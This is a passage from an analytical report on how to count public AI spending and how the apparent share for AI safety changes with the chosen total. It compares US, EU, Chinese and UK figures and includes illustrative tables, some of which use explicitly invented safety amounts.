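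These shares allow a rough estimate for the three recipients of American grants. If all of SK Hynix's support counts as AI, none of Texas Instruments' does, and TSMC's counts at either 15 or 51 percent, AI's part of their combined $8.7 billion is $1.4 billion (17 percent) or $3.8 billion (44 percent). TSMC's company-wide shares may not match what it makes in Arizona, and three recipients cannot represent the whole programme. Still, both 0 and 100 percent seem to be poor assumptions for the United States. For the factories in Dresden and Kumamoto, a share close to zero is more plausible.

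The third phase of China's Big Fund put 17 percent of its capital into the national AI fund. The share that goes to AI could be higher, because the rest of the capital can still pay for factories that make AI chips.

### The US act at different AI shares

The $52.7 billion in the US act comes to about $10.5 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. The table multiplies this by each of four possible AI shares and adds Stanford HAI's $5.9 billion for 2024. The figure it uses for government spending on AI safety, $50 million a year, is invented.

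| AI share of the act | AI part per year | Total with grants and contracts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $5.9bn | 0.85% |
| 10% | $1.1bn | $6.9bn | 0.72% |
| 50% | $5.3bn | $11.1bn | 0.45% |
| 100% | $10.5bn | $16.4bn | 0.30% |

Depending on the assumed share, the total may hardly change or nearly triple. Spreading the money evenly over time adds another error, because the government has not paid it at a steady rate. The table also leaves out the tax credit, which could add several billion dollars a year at the higher shares.

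In a comparison with safety research, it is usually best to count 0 percent of the factory subsidies as AI spending. A grant to build a clean room does not pay for AI research, and the safety figure includes no similar spending. The $11 billion for research is harder to classify because some of it could pay for research on AI chips, which NITRD's AI figures can include. An analyst could count that part if project records identify it. A total meant to show how much a government supports the whole AI industry should include the factory subsidies on a separate line, with the AI share stated.

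### Private data centres that governments endorse

Some of the largest sums announced for national AI programmes are mostly private money. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House and said they planned to invest $500 billion over four years. At a summit in Paris the next month, the French government announced €109 billion for AI in France, almost all of it from companies and foreign investors. Stanford HAI notes that Stargate has since added partnerships in countries including the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, India and Norway. Nvidia promotes a similar model, often with local telecoms companies, and many governments describe the resulting projects as national infrastructure.

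Spending on a project like Stargate is private even when a government endorses it, because companies choose the sites, raise the money, own the machines and keep the profits. Counting Stargate as American public investment would add $125 billion a year, about 21 times the federal AI grants and contracts for 2024. The safety share in the first row of the previous table would then fall from 0.85 to 0.04 percent, even though government spending had not changed.

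Public spending totals should exclude the private funding for the EU's gigafactories for the same reason. Open Future points out that the operators may rent capacity to customers anywhere in the world, including large American cloud companies. Counting the full €30 billion as European public investment would include any data centre hall that Microsoft, for example, rented.

Ownership can still be unclear, because public agencies often rent time in private data centres and a foreign government may own one of the investors. The rent counts as public spending by the agency that pays it and may already appear in government contract records. France's €109 billion included €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Some of that could count as Emirati public investment, but none of it counts as French public investment.

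Governments do support many private data centres indirectly, with cheap land, cheap power or tax relief. Only the discount is a public contribution. Suppose a company builds a €3 billion data centre that uses 100 megawatts around the clock:

| Support | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of public land worth €20m | 5% annual rent | €1.0m |
| Power from a state utility at €10 per megawatt-hour below the market price | 876,000 megawatt-hours × €10 | €8.8m |
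| No sales tax on €2bn of servers | 6% tax, spread over 5 years | €24.0m |
| Total | | €33.8m |

Over five years the support comes to €169 million, less than 6 percent of the cost of building the site. Counting the full construction cost as public spending would overstate the subsidy almost eighteenfold.

Tax relief is the largest item in the example, and it can also be large in practice. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other US state, gave up about $928 million in sales tax on their equipment in fiscal year 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission. That is more than the total value of the federal AI contracts and Other Transaction Agreements that Stanford HAI found for 2024. Much of the equipment ran ordinary websites and cloud services, so only part of the relief supported AI.

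Tax relief rarely appears in AI spending totals because it is revenue that a government never collects. Analysts who include it should list it on a separate line and do the same for every country. Public land offered below market rent needs the same treatment. A US order of January 2025, since revoked, directed agencies to offer federal sites to AI data centres through competitive bidding, which involves no land subsidy if the winner pays market rent.

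Cheap electricity for data centres is the hardest item to classify. If a state utility accepts a lower profit, the public bears the cost. If it charges households more to make up the difference, the data centre still receives a subsidy, but the money never passes through a government budget.

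## Why estimates for the same country differ

Two estimates of a country's AI spending can differ because they measure different things, such as federal grants and all university research, in which case both can be right. If they measure the same thing and still differ, at least one must be wrong. Most of the large gaps between published figures come partly from differences in what was measured and partly from error.

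The table below lists the main estimates, including one from Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. According to Fonteneau and colleagues, Eticas collected data from EU funding sources and found that the EU had allocated €10 billion to AI projects between 2014 and 2020.

| Place and year | Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2019 | Yamashita and colleagues | NIH and NSF projects that develop or use AI | $1.6bn |
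| US, 2019 | Stanford HAI | Grants from all federal agencies, as obligations | $0.43bn |
| US, 2020 | Evas and colleagues | AI research in the public sector | €2.2bn |
| US, 2023 | Stanford HAI | Federal grants, contracts and OTAs, as obligations | $4.9bn |
| US, 2023 | Fonteneau and colleagues | AI research in the public sector | €23.4bn |
| US, fiscal 2024 | NITRD | Federal AI research budgets | $3.9bn |
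| US, September 2023 to March 2026 | Denford and colleagues | Federal contracts | $7.2bn obligated, $91.8bn in ceilings |
| EU, 2014–20 | Eticas | AI projects with EU funding | €10bn |
| EU, 2020 | Evas and colleagues | Public and private AI investment | €12.7–16.0bn |
| EU, 2023 | Fonteneau and colleagues | Public and private AI investment | €257bn, including €69bn public |
| Europe with the UK, 2023 | Stanford HAI | Public contracts, mostly ceilings | $0.7bn |
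| China, 2018 | CSET | Public AI research | $2.0–8.4bn |

Two estimates for the same country can differ in the kinds of spending they include, how analysts decide what counts as AI, whose money counts as public, the stage at which they record the money, and the year. The three comparisons below show how much each difference matters.

### US research grants in 2019

According to ITIF, the OECD's project search found $1.6 billion of AI-related research at just two agencies, NIH and the NSF. Stanford HAI's cumulative series covers AI grants from all federal agencies. It rises from $0.67 billion at the end of 2018 to $1.10 billion at the end of 2019, which implies $0.43 billion in grants for 2019. Annual grants in that series do not pass $1.6 billion until 2021.

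Adjusting for scope widens the gap, because Stanford HAI covers more agencies than the OECD does. In 2024, the NSF and the health department, which includes NIH, awarded 79 percent of AI grant money. If their share was the same in 2019, Stanford HAI's figure for them would be about $0.34 billion, $1.3 billion less than the OECD's.

Stanford HAI's new counting rule, which leaves out money from before AI first appears in an award's records, probably explains most of the gap. The 2025 edition still counted whole awards, much as the OECD counts whole projects. It showed grants growing about nineteenfold in ten years, to $4.5 billion in 2023. If they grew at a constant rate, they came to about $1.4 billion in 2019, including $1.1 billion from the NSF and the health department. The rule change would then account for about $0.8 billion of the gap.

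This part of the difference comes mostly from how analysts define an AI project. They can reasonably disagree about whether a brain-imaging project that began using machine learning in its fourth year was an AI project in its first. But if the team used machine learning all along and only the project's description changed, the newer rule wrongly excludes the early years.

About $0.5 billion of the difference remains. Stanford HAI's extra step of removing matches that are not really about AI is a likelier cause than the choice of search terms, because the two sources share their core terms.

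Estimates may also differ because the searches cover different texts. The OECD searched project abstracts, while Stanford HAI searches the descriptions in federal spending records. If many of those descriptions were only a line long in 2019, the search would have missed projects whose abstracts mention AI. In Stanford HAI's data, the NSF gave the most AI grant money until a steep rise in the health department's AI grants, which began in 2020. That rise could reflect a surge in medical AI, fuller descriptions, or both, and nobody seems to have checked which.

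The year covered and the stage at which spending is counted explain little of the gap between these estimates. Both sources count money that agencies awarded, and shifting Stanford HAI's figure by three months to match the US fiscal year would change it by less than $0.1 billion. The OECD's figure is not a firm benchmark, because the OECD itself warned, as Science|Business noted, that it might not accurately reflect funding for AI research.

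### US public research in 2023

For 2023, Stanford HAI's series implies $4.9 billion in federal grants, contracts and OTAs. Fonteneau and colleagues' figures imply €23.4 billion of public AI research, or about $25 billion at that year's average exchange rate. The second figure is five times the first, even though it covers only research and Stanford HAI's also includes purchases. It is six times the $4.0 billion in grants alone.

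Adjusting for when each source counts the money does not narrow the gap. Stanford HAI counts a grant when the agency commits the money, but national accounts record research as it takes place. If researchers spend a typical grant evenly over three years, the grants from 2021 to 2023 paid for about $3.0 billion of research in 2023, less than the $4.0 billion that agencies committed that year.

The definition of "public" explains part of the gap, because Fonteneau and colleagues sort research by industry instead of by who pays for it. This difference could explain the whole gap only if federal grants paid for just 16 percent of the AI research in education, health and public administration. That share is implausibly low, because the federal government is the largest funder of university research.

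The rest of the difference comes mainly from the share of research assumed to be AI. Federal agencies had $192.2 billion for R&D in fiscal year 2025 and reported $4.2 billion of it, or 2.2 percent, to NITRD as AI research. Fonteneau and colleagues do not list the AI share they use for the United States, but their average for EU countries is 8.6 percent. Applying that average to the same federal budget would give $16.5 billion, almost four times as much.

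If the AI share accounts for a factor of four, the remaining factor is about 1.6, which would be consistent with federal money paying for roughly 60 percent of the research in the three industries. Together, the two explanations could therefore account for the gap, though this is only a rough check because it uses a European coefficient.

An older estimate supports the view that the AI share matters most. Evas and colleagues used the same general method and put public AI research in the United States at €2.2 billion for 2020, about a tenth of the newer figure for 2023. Both studies attribute about a quarter of American AI research to the public sector, and total research spending did not grow tenfold in three years, so almost all of the increase must come from the AI share. With the older share, the top-down estimate for 2023 would probably be lower than Stanford HAI's total for grants.

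The evidence does not clearly favour either share. In the OECD's project search, four of the 13 funders, including the NSF, devoted 10 to 15 percent of their 2019 funding to AI-related projects, so a coefficient of 8.6 percent is believable for a general science agency if every project that uses AI counts in full. But the other nine funders had lower shares, including NIH, which has a much larger budget than the NSF, so a single national coefficient probably overstates AI research in medicine.

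### EU investment in 2020 and 2023

The two estimates that differ most both use the method from a 2020 Joint Research Centre report. Evas and colleagues put AI investment in the EU at no more than €16 billion for 2020, and Fonteneau and colleagues put it at €257 billion for 2023.

Both studies cover the same 27 countries and the same ten kinds of spending, and both take their spending figures from similar statistics. The definition of "public" cannot explain the difference either, because the totals include the private sector. The remaining possible explanations are the year, the share of spending counted as AI, and the underlying data.

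The table compares the two estimates item by item. The last column shows roughly what the newer study would have found with the older study's AI shares. It is calculated by dividing each published amount by the newer study's AI share, which gives total spending on that item, and multiplying the total by the older study's average share.

| Item | Evas and colleagues, 2020 | Fonteneau and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 spending with the older AI shares |
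|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of IT specialists | €3.4bn | €101.3bn | €6.7bn |
| Hardware, software and telecoms equipment | €4.6bn | €95.4bn | €5.6bn |
| R&D | €4.8bn | €33.4bn | About €6bn |
| Training, brands, design and organisational capital | €1.4bn | €26.6bn | €2.0bn |
| Pay of university teachers | €1.9bn | €0.3bn | €2.4bn |
| Total | €16bn | €257bn | About €23bn |

The R&D figure in the last column is the least certain. Evas and colleagues do not give a single average coefficient for research, so the figure is based on the assumption that research spending grew as fast as spending on equipment and software. Three countries with coefficients of zero are also missing from some rows.

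Total spending on hardware, software and telecoms equipment rose by only about a quarter, from roughly €350 billion to €430 billion, while the share assumed to be AI rose about seventeenfold. Across all ten items, the higher AI shares account for about €234 billion of the €241 billion gap.

Some of the increase in the AI shares must be real, because AI was a larger part of the economy in 2023 than in 2020. The Joint Research Centre's own forecasts suggest how much. Its second edition forecast AI investment of €22.4 billion by 2025, and Evas and colleagues forecast more than €30 billion. Even if investment had kept growing at 51 percent a year, the fastest rate they found for 2019, it would have reached about €55 billion in 2023. Growth therefore explains at most €39 billion of the gap.

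The remaining €200 billion or so comes mostly from the different evidence the studies used to estimate the AI shares. The newer study used more recent patents and a different rule for identifying AI patents. The published figures don't show how much of the difference comes from each change, because neither study applied its rule to the other's data.

The newer estimate is about 30 times the older one, but the average AI share is only 15 times as high. The remaining factor of two implies that total pay for IT specialists doubled in three years, from about €320 billion to €640 billion. That is hard to believe, and it adds to the suspicion that the newer estimate counts many specialists twice.

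The two studies agree much more closely on how countries compare. Evas and colleagues found that the US invested about twice as much as the EU in the items they could compare. Fonteneau and colleagues' figures for research, data and equipment give a ratio of 2.4. The studies disagree on public research, where the US amount grew from 2.3 to 4.3 times the EU's.

### Which differences are real disagreements

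The next table divides each gap into the part that definitions or timing can explain and the remainder. The amounts are approximate.

| Comparison | Gap | Both figures can be right | Disagreement or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and NSF grants, 2019 | $1.3bn | $0.8bn, from when an award starts to count | $0.5bn, from filtering or the texts searched |
| US public research, 2023 | $21bn | $9bn, from whose money counts as public | $12bn, from AI's share of research |
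| EU investment, 2020 and 2023 | €241bn | At most €39bn, from growth | At least €200bn, from AI shares and possible double counting |

The clearest factual disagreement is over Europe. The two studies' estimates of AI's share of IT specialists' pay are about 1 percent and about 16 percent, although both were meant to measure the same thing in the same countries. The share could not plausibly have grown enough between 2020 and 2023 for both estimates to be right.

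The $12 billion for the United States is harder to classify. Part of it may come from a difference in definition, because papers that merely use AI can raise the coefficient, while agencies report only the AI part of such work to NITRD. The assumption that money divides between fields in the same proportions as papers and patents may also be false. Nobody has published the data needed to separate the two effects.

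The disagreement over grants would be the easiest to settle. NIH and the NSF could run both the OECD's search code and Stanford HAI's method on the same list of projects, and researchers could then read a sample of the projects where the results differ. For IT pay, a survey of how public-sector IT staff spend their time would be better evidence than patents or university places.

### Published comparisons

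No one seems to have published a full reconciliation of these estimates. Colvin and colleagues' 2019 framework came closest, but it was for comparing the US and China. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) has a chapter on the problems of analysing EU funding data.

Fonteneau and colleagues list several earlier studies, including those by the Joint Research Centre, Brookings and the OECD, and conclude that these "cannot be easily compared". They do not explain why their own total is 16 times the older European one, which used a similarly broad list of investments. They suggest that future work could use project and procurement records to improve their AI shares, which would help reconcile the two kinds of estimate.

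Their summary of the Brookings study also mixes up these measures, describing the study as "revealing a $4.6 billion rise in AI R&D spending". The $4.6 billion was a total of contract ceilings, not a rise or a sum spent on research. In Larson and colleagues' figures, the money agencies had committed rose by $414 million, less than a tenth of that amount. TIME made a similar mistake when it cited the potential value of contracts as evidence that government spending on AI had "exploded".

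Growth rates can mislead when they cover different lengths of time. A later Brookings article says that US federal AI spending is growing faster than AI spending worldwide, based on a 966 percent increase in federal obligations and a forecast of 44 percent annual growth for the world. But the federal figure compares contracts from about 20 months with contracts from the following 31 months. Adjusting for this gives growth of roughly 150 percent a year, which is still faster than the world forecast, but by much less than the two original percentages suggest.

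Stanford HAI compares twelve years of US public investment, $20.4 billion, with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. That makes private investment look 14 times as large as public investment, but the 2025 private total is almost 50 times public investment in 2024.

Quartz reports China's private investment in 2025 alongside the $184 billion that guidance funds have put into AI companies since 2000. Adding one year's average guidance fund investment to the private figure gives $20–30 billion. Adding the full $184 billion gives $196 billion, which seems to close much of the gap with the US but counts more than two decades of guidance fund investment as if it were made in one year.

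## How the safety share changes with the denominator

Suppose governments in the EU spend €100 million a year on AI safety, an invented figure. The totals below come from Fonteneau and colleagues' estimates for 2023, and each row includes the rows above it.

| What the total includes | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI research | €5.4bn | 1.8% |
| Data and equipment | €17.3bn | 0.6% |
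| Training, teachers' pay, brands, design and organisational capital | €20.6bn | 0.5% |
| Pay of IT specialists, which completes the public total | €69.0bn | 0.14% |
| Private AI investment | €257bn | 0.04% |

The pay of IT specialists is the largest item in the public total and the one with the weakest evidence. If the estimate counts many specialists twice and the public total is really about €30 billion, the safety share of that total would be 0.33 percent rather than 0.14 percent.

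Even AI's share of research is uncertain. Using the EU average for patents alone, instead of the midpoint between patents and papers, would cut the estimate of public AI research to roughly €2 billion and raise the safety share to about 5 percent. Using papers alone would lower the safety share to about 1.1 percent.

A percentage quoted without its total is hard to interpret. Under Evas and colleagues' older method, public AI investment in the EU totalled €5.2 billion in 2020, so €100 million in safety spending would be 1.9 percent. Under the newer method, almost the same percentage is safety's share of research spending alone.

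### The United States and China

The next table does the same for a hypothetical $100 million of safety spending in the United States. It starts with the federal AI grants that Stanford HAI found for 2024. For chip subsidies, it uses the full amount of the 2022 chip act, spread evenly over five years.

| What the total includes | Amount per year | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI grants | $5.1bn | 2.0% |
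| Contracts and Other Transaction Agreements | $5.9bn | 1.7% |
| Chip subsidies | $16.4bn | 0.6% |
| The government's stake in Intel | $25.3bn | 0.4% |

The last row counts at least $5.7 billion twice, because the government paid for its Intel shares partly with chip awards it had already promised. The purchase was also a one-time transaction in 2025, so its full value doesn't belong in an annual total.

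The order of the rows affects how much each item appears to lower the share. In this order, purchases lower it by about 0.3 percentage points. If the chip subsidies came first, purchases would lower it by only 0.03 points, because the total would already be much larger. The final share is the same in either order.

The choice of research estimate matters as much as all these additions. The $100 million is 2.6 percent of the AI research that federal agencies reported to NITRD for fiscal year 2024, but 0.4 percent of the public AI research that Fonteneau and colleagues estimate for 2023. Their estimate includes university research that the federal government did not fund. Either percentage could be called "safety's share of US public AI research".

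China needs a range for every item:

| What the total includes | Amount per year | Safety share of $100m |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI research | $2.0–8.4bn | 1.2–5.0% |
| Purchases | $2.3–14.0bn | 0.7–4.4% |
| State money for chips | $5.3–23.0bn | 0.4–1.9% |
| Guidance funds' AI investment | $7.3–31.0bn | 0.3–1.4% |

The research and guidance fund figures are CSET's for 2018. The lower figure for purchases covers only military contracts with a published price in 2023 and 2024. The upper figure is the $5.6 billion a year that Beraja and colleagues give, without documentation, for all government purchases of AI. The chip figures assume that the third phase of the Big Fund is invested either slowly or quickly.

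No single year had this mix of spending, so the table can only show how sensitive the share is to the choice of denominator. The chip money and the guidance funds both buy stakes in companies, so their subsidy equivalent could be much smaller than the amounts in the table. Acharya and Arnold also urged readers to take only "rough orders of magnitude" from their research figures, so a share calculated from those figures is just as rough. It would be fair to describe the first row as "a few percent of public AI research in 2018", but "1.2 percent" would be too precise.

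### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK publishes a budget for AI safety work. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced AI models and studies how to reduce their risks. Its budget is £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025).

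In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. The table uses the £60 million planned for 2026/27, the current year.

| UK total | Amount per year | £60m as a percentage |
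|---|---|---|
| Public AI contracts, 2024 | £0.36bn | 17% |
| UKRI's targeted AI funding, 2026–30 | £0.40bn | 15% |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | £0.50bn | 12% |
| Public AI research, 2023 | £1.9bn | 3.2% |
| AI research, data and equipment, public and private, 2023 | £24bn | 0.25% |

The highest percentage is almost 70 times the lowest. None of the five totals is a perfect match for the institute's budget.

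The 17 percent figure divides the institute's budget by Stanford HAI's total for British AI contracts in 2024, which was $454.4 million. That total is two years too early for the comparison, consists mostly of contract ceilings and leaves out grants. The two amounts also cover different kinds of spending, because much of the institute's budget pays its own staff, and a database of contracts includes none of that pay.

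UKRI's funding covers the right years and is mainly for research. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts it at £1.6 billion over four years and says UKRI will also spend significant sums on AI elsewhere in its budget. But DSIT budgets for the institute separately from UKRI, so the £1.6 billion excludes the institute's money. Adding that money to the total turns the 15 percent ratio into a 13 percent share.

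The Action Plan's total is the only one of the five that clearly includes the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £2 billion for the plan, of which £240 million goes to the institute. The £240 million is also the sum of DSIT's four annual budgets, so the numerator and the denominator probably cover the same period. But the plan is one programme, and most British AI research gets its funding elsewhere.

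The plan's money also seems to include up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* describes the unit as a venture fund that has made its first equity investment, in the AI infrastructure company Callosum. If the fund pays market prices for the shares it buys, the subsidy equivalent is zero. An analyst who counts only subsidies would then leave out the fund and divide by £1.5 billion, which makes the institute's share 16 percent.

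Combining the programmes gives a broader total but may count some money twice. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer as a separate commitment. Adding that and UKRI's £1.6 billion to the Action Plan gives £4.35 billion over the period, and the institute's share falls to 5.5 percent. But the plan and UKRI's funding may both include the £1 billion expansion of the AI Research Resource. Counting it once gives a total of £3.35 billion and a share of 7.2 percent.

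The last two rows of the table use Fonteneau and colleagues' estimates for 2023, when the institute barely existed. The £1.9 billion can include research that the government did not fund. The £24 billion includes private companies' spending, because the study does not split British data and equipment between the public and private sectors.

The most useful results for a comparison with research are 3 percent and 13 percent. The lower one treats a fixed proportion of all public research as AI research, while the higher one counts only money that UKRI targets at AI. Both leave out safety work that other bodies fund. For example, ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, has funded the Safeguarded AI programme, and universities may have safety grants from UKRI.

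The numerator is also uncertain. DSIT lists the institute's whole budget under R&D, although the OECD's rules would probably exclude routine tests of new models. If a third of the £60 million paid for such tests, the institute's share of public AI research would fall from 3.2 to 2.1 percent.

A wider definition of safety would have the opposite effect. HM Treasury groups the institute's extra £120 million with three other items under the heading "AI Security": £165 million to guard against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million for cyber defences. The package covers both protection from the misuse of AI and the use of AI against dangers that predate it. Counting the full £415 million, rather than only the institute's money, would more than triple the recorded new safety spending.

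### How country rankings can flip

If the US and Europe each spent $100 million on safety, either could appear to give it a larger share of its AI money:

| Total | United States | Europe | US safety share | European safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts, 2024 | $0.81bn | $1.25bn | 12.3% | 8.0% |
| Public AI research, 2023 | $25.3bn | $5.9bn | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The US has the higher safety share of contracts because its contract total is smaller, and the EU has the higher safety share of research for the same reason. We assume both spend the same amount on safety, so neither ranking indicates a difference in safety spending.

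The contract comparison also compares American obligations with European ceilings. Its result depends on whether the UK is included, as it is in the European contract total but not in the EU's research total. Without British contracts, the European total drops to $0.80 billion and the safety share rises to 12.6 percent, just above the American share. Adding the UK to the research total instead lowers the European safety share of research to 1.2 percent, still three times the American share.

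There is a general condition for a flip. Let S be a country's safety spending and T its total AI spending. Country A has a higher safety share than country B when

S(A) ÷ S(B) > T(A) ÷ T(B)

When an analyst switches to another total but keeps the same safety figures, the ratio of the two countries' totals changes while the ratio of their safety spending stays the same. Their ranking by safety share therefore flips whenever the ratio of their safety spending lies between the old and new ratios of their totals.

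In the table, the American contract total is 0.65 times the European one, and the American research total is 4.3 times the EU's. If the US spends between 0.65 and 4.3 times as much on safety as Europe does, its safety share is higher than Europe's as a fraction of contracts but lower as a fraction of research. Above that range, the US share is higher on both measures, and below it, lower on both.

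A flip can also happen within a single study. In Fonteneau and colleagues' figures for 2023, the US has 4.3 times the EU's public AI research but only 2.4 times its combined public and private investment in AI research, data and equipment. Suppose the US spends €300 million on safety and the EU spends €100 million:

| Total | US safety share | EU safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI research | 1.3% | 1.8% |
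| AI research, data and equipment, public and private | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The ranking changes because Europe's AI spending has a different mix. Both rows use the same method, year and exchange rates, so better data of the same kind would not stop the ranking from changing.

Uncertainty about one country's total can make a ranking impossible. If the US and China each spent $100 million on safety, that would be 2.0 percent of US federal AI grants and anywhere from 1.2 to 5.0 percent of China's public AI research spending. China could therefore rank above or below the US, even before counting purchases, chips or state equity. A ranking is reliable only if it holds at both ends of the Chinese range.

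### Matching safety spending to the total

The safety figure has to cover the same kinds of spending as the total. If an analyst adds a category such as computing or salaries to the denominator, they should also add any safety spending they find in it to the numerator. Otherwise the share falls even when governments treat safety no worse than the rest of AI.

Computing time is a good test because researchers often get it free. Imagine a country that gives £400 million a year in AI grants, including £12 million for safety. It also runs a supercomputer for AI research that costs £50 million a year and provides 40 million hours of chip time, so each hour costs £1.25. Safety researchers use 2 million hours.

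| How the analyst counts safety researchers' computing | Safety spending | AI spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | £12.0m | £450m | 2.7% |
| At the machine's cost | £14.5m | £450m | 3.2% |
| At a commercial price of £2.50 an hour | £17.0m | £450m | 3.8% |

The middle row is correct. Safety researchers used 5 percent of the machine, and the total counts the machine at cost, so the numerator should include 5 percent of that cost. Using the commercial price in the numerator overstates the share.

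Computing that companies donate is private spending, so it belongs in neither the public safety figure nor the public total. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is up to twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the lab.

Suppose a government gives €300 million in AI grants, including €6 million for safety. An analyst adds €900 million in salaries for the AI work of IT specialists on the public payroll, which brings the total to €1.2 billion. A public regulator also employs 100 people to check the safety of AI systems, at an average cost of €80,000 each. Sixty of them are IT specialists, and the other 40 are lawyers and managers.

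| What the safety figure includes | Safety spending | Safety share of €1.2bn |
|---|---|---|
| Grants only | €6.0m | 0.5% |
| Grants and the regulator's IT specialists | €10.8m | 0.9% |
| Grants and all of the regulator's staff | €14.0m | 1.2% |

The middle row is correct here too. The total excludes pay for lawyers and managers, so the safety figure should also exclude it. To include the pay of lawyers who work on safety, an analyst would first need to add to the total the pay of lawyers who work on AI in every other public body.

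The UK institute's £60 million budget already covers its staff, so adding their pay separately would count it twice.

A search for safety spending will find little or nothing in some categories, such as subsidies for chip factories. Including those categories in the total lowers the safety share almost automatically, so the share mainly reflects how much a country spends on factories.

Matching is hardest when the total is a top-down estimate, because such a total contains no list of projects to search. One solution is to estimate safety spending top-down as well. Let R be all public research spending, a the share of scientific papers that concern AI, and s the share of those AI papers that concern safety. Then

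safety share = (R × a × s) ÷ (R × a) = s

The spending figure and AI's share of research both cancel out, leaving safety's share of AI papers, whatever the government spends. That share measures what researchers publish, so an analyst still needs records of actual safety spending to learn how much money goes to safety.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

The best-known target for safety funding is a share of research budgets. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to what these companies and funders spend on AI capabilities.

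The target's wording partly defines the denominator. The target applies to R&D, which excludes purchases of finished software, factory subsidies and most state equity. It also applies to each funder's own budget, so a science agency could meet it even if its government as a whole did not.

The target's wording does not specify what counts as AI research, so the table shows what a third would cost under several definitions. The last two rows show the result of wrongly applying the target to totals that include more than R&D.

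| Total | Amount | One-third |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies' core AI research, fiscal 2025 | $2.4bn | $0.8bn |
| US agencies' core AI research and crosscut, fiscal 2025 | $4.2bn | $1.4bn |
| China's public AI research, 2018 | $2.0–8.4bn | $0.7–2.8bn |
| EU public AI research, 2023 | €5.4bn | €1.8bn |
| EU public AI research, data and equipment, 2023 | €17.3bn | €5.8bn |
| All EU public AI investment, 2023 | €69.0bn | €23.0bn |

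A third of all public AI investment in the EU would be more than four times the estimated public spending on AI research, so no government could meet a target of that size through research alone.

The definition matters even for a single agency. NIH reported $289 million of core AI research for 2025, and a third of that is $96 million. Including the AI parts of its other research raises the total to $1,265 million and the third to $422 million, so NIH would have to spend more on AI safety and ethics than it currently spends on all its core AI research. The phrase about capabilities suggests that core research is the better base, since a study that uses an existing AI tool to read heart scans does not make AI more capable. But the proposal refers to the whole AI R&D budget, which could include that study.

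The numerator is also broader than in the earlier examples because it includes ethical use. Research on whether a hiring algorithm treats women fairly could count towards the one-third target, even though an institute that tests for dangerous capabilities might never fund it. Comparing only the UK institute's budget with the target would therefore understate how close the UK is to meeting it.

Even so, the UK is probably well short of a third. UKRI's targeted AI funding and the institute's budget together come to £460 million a year, of which the institute accounts for £60 million, or 13 percent. To reach a third, the government would have to move another £93 million a year to safety from other AI research, or add £140 million a year in new money. The second figure is higher because new money would also raise the total, to £600 million, of which safety would get £200 million. Any safety and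 ethics research that UKRI already funds would reduce both amounts. The extra £120 million announced in October would close less than half of either gap if the government spread it over three years.

### Published safety shares

No government or research group seems to have published a safety share for all of a country's public AI spending in 2025 or 2026. The closest substitutes are shares calculated from programme budgets that list safety separately, but each covers only one programme.

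| Programme | Safety line | Total used | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | £240m for the AI Security Institute | £2bn | 12% |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹205m for Safe and Trusted AI | ₹103.7bn over five years | 0.20% |

On these figures, the UK's safety share is 60 times India's. Part of that difference is real, since £240 million is worth about a hundred times as much as ₹205 million. But each total is a plan for a single programme, and each government can fund safety outside that programme.

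The shares can also change when the plans change. If the new money for the UK institute is part of the Action Plan, the institute's share rises to 17 percent, or £360 million out of £2.12 billion. India's government cut its estimate of the mission's 2025–26 spending to ₹8 billion. If it still spent a fifth of the safety money that year, safety's share was about 0.5 percent, two and a half times the share in the plan.
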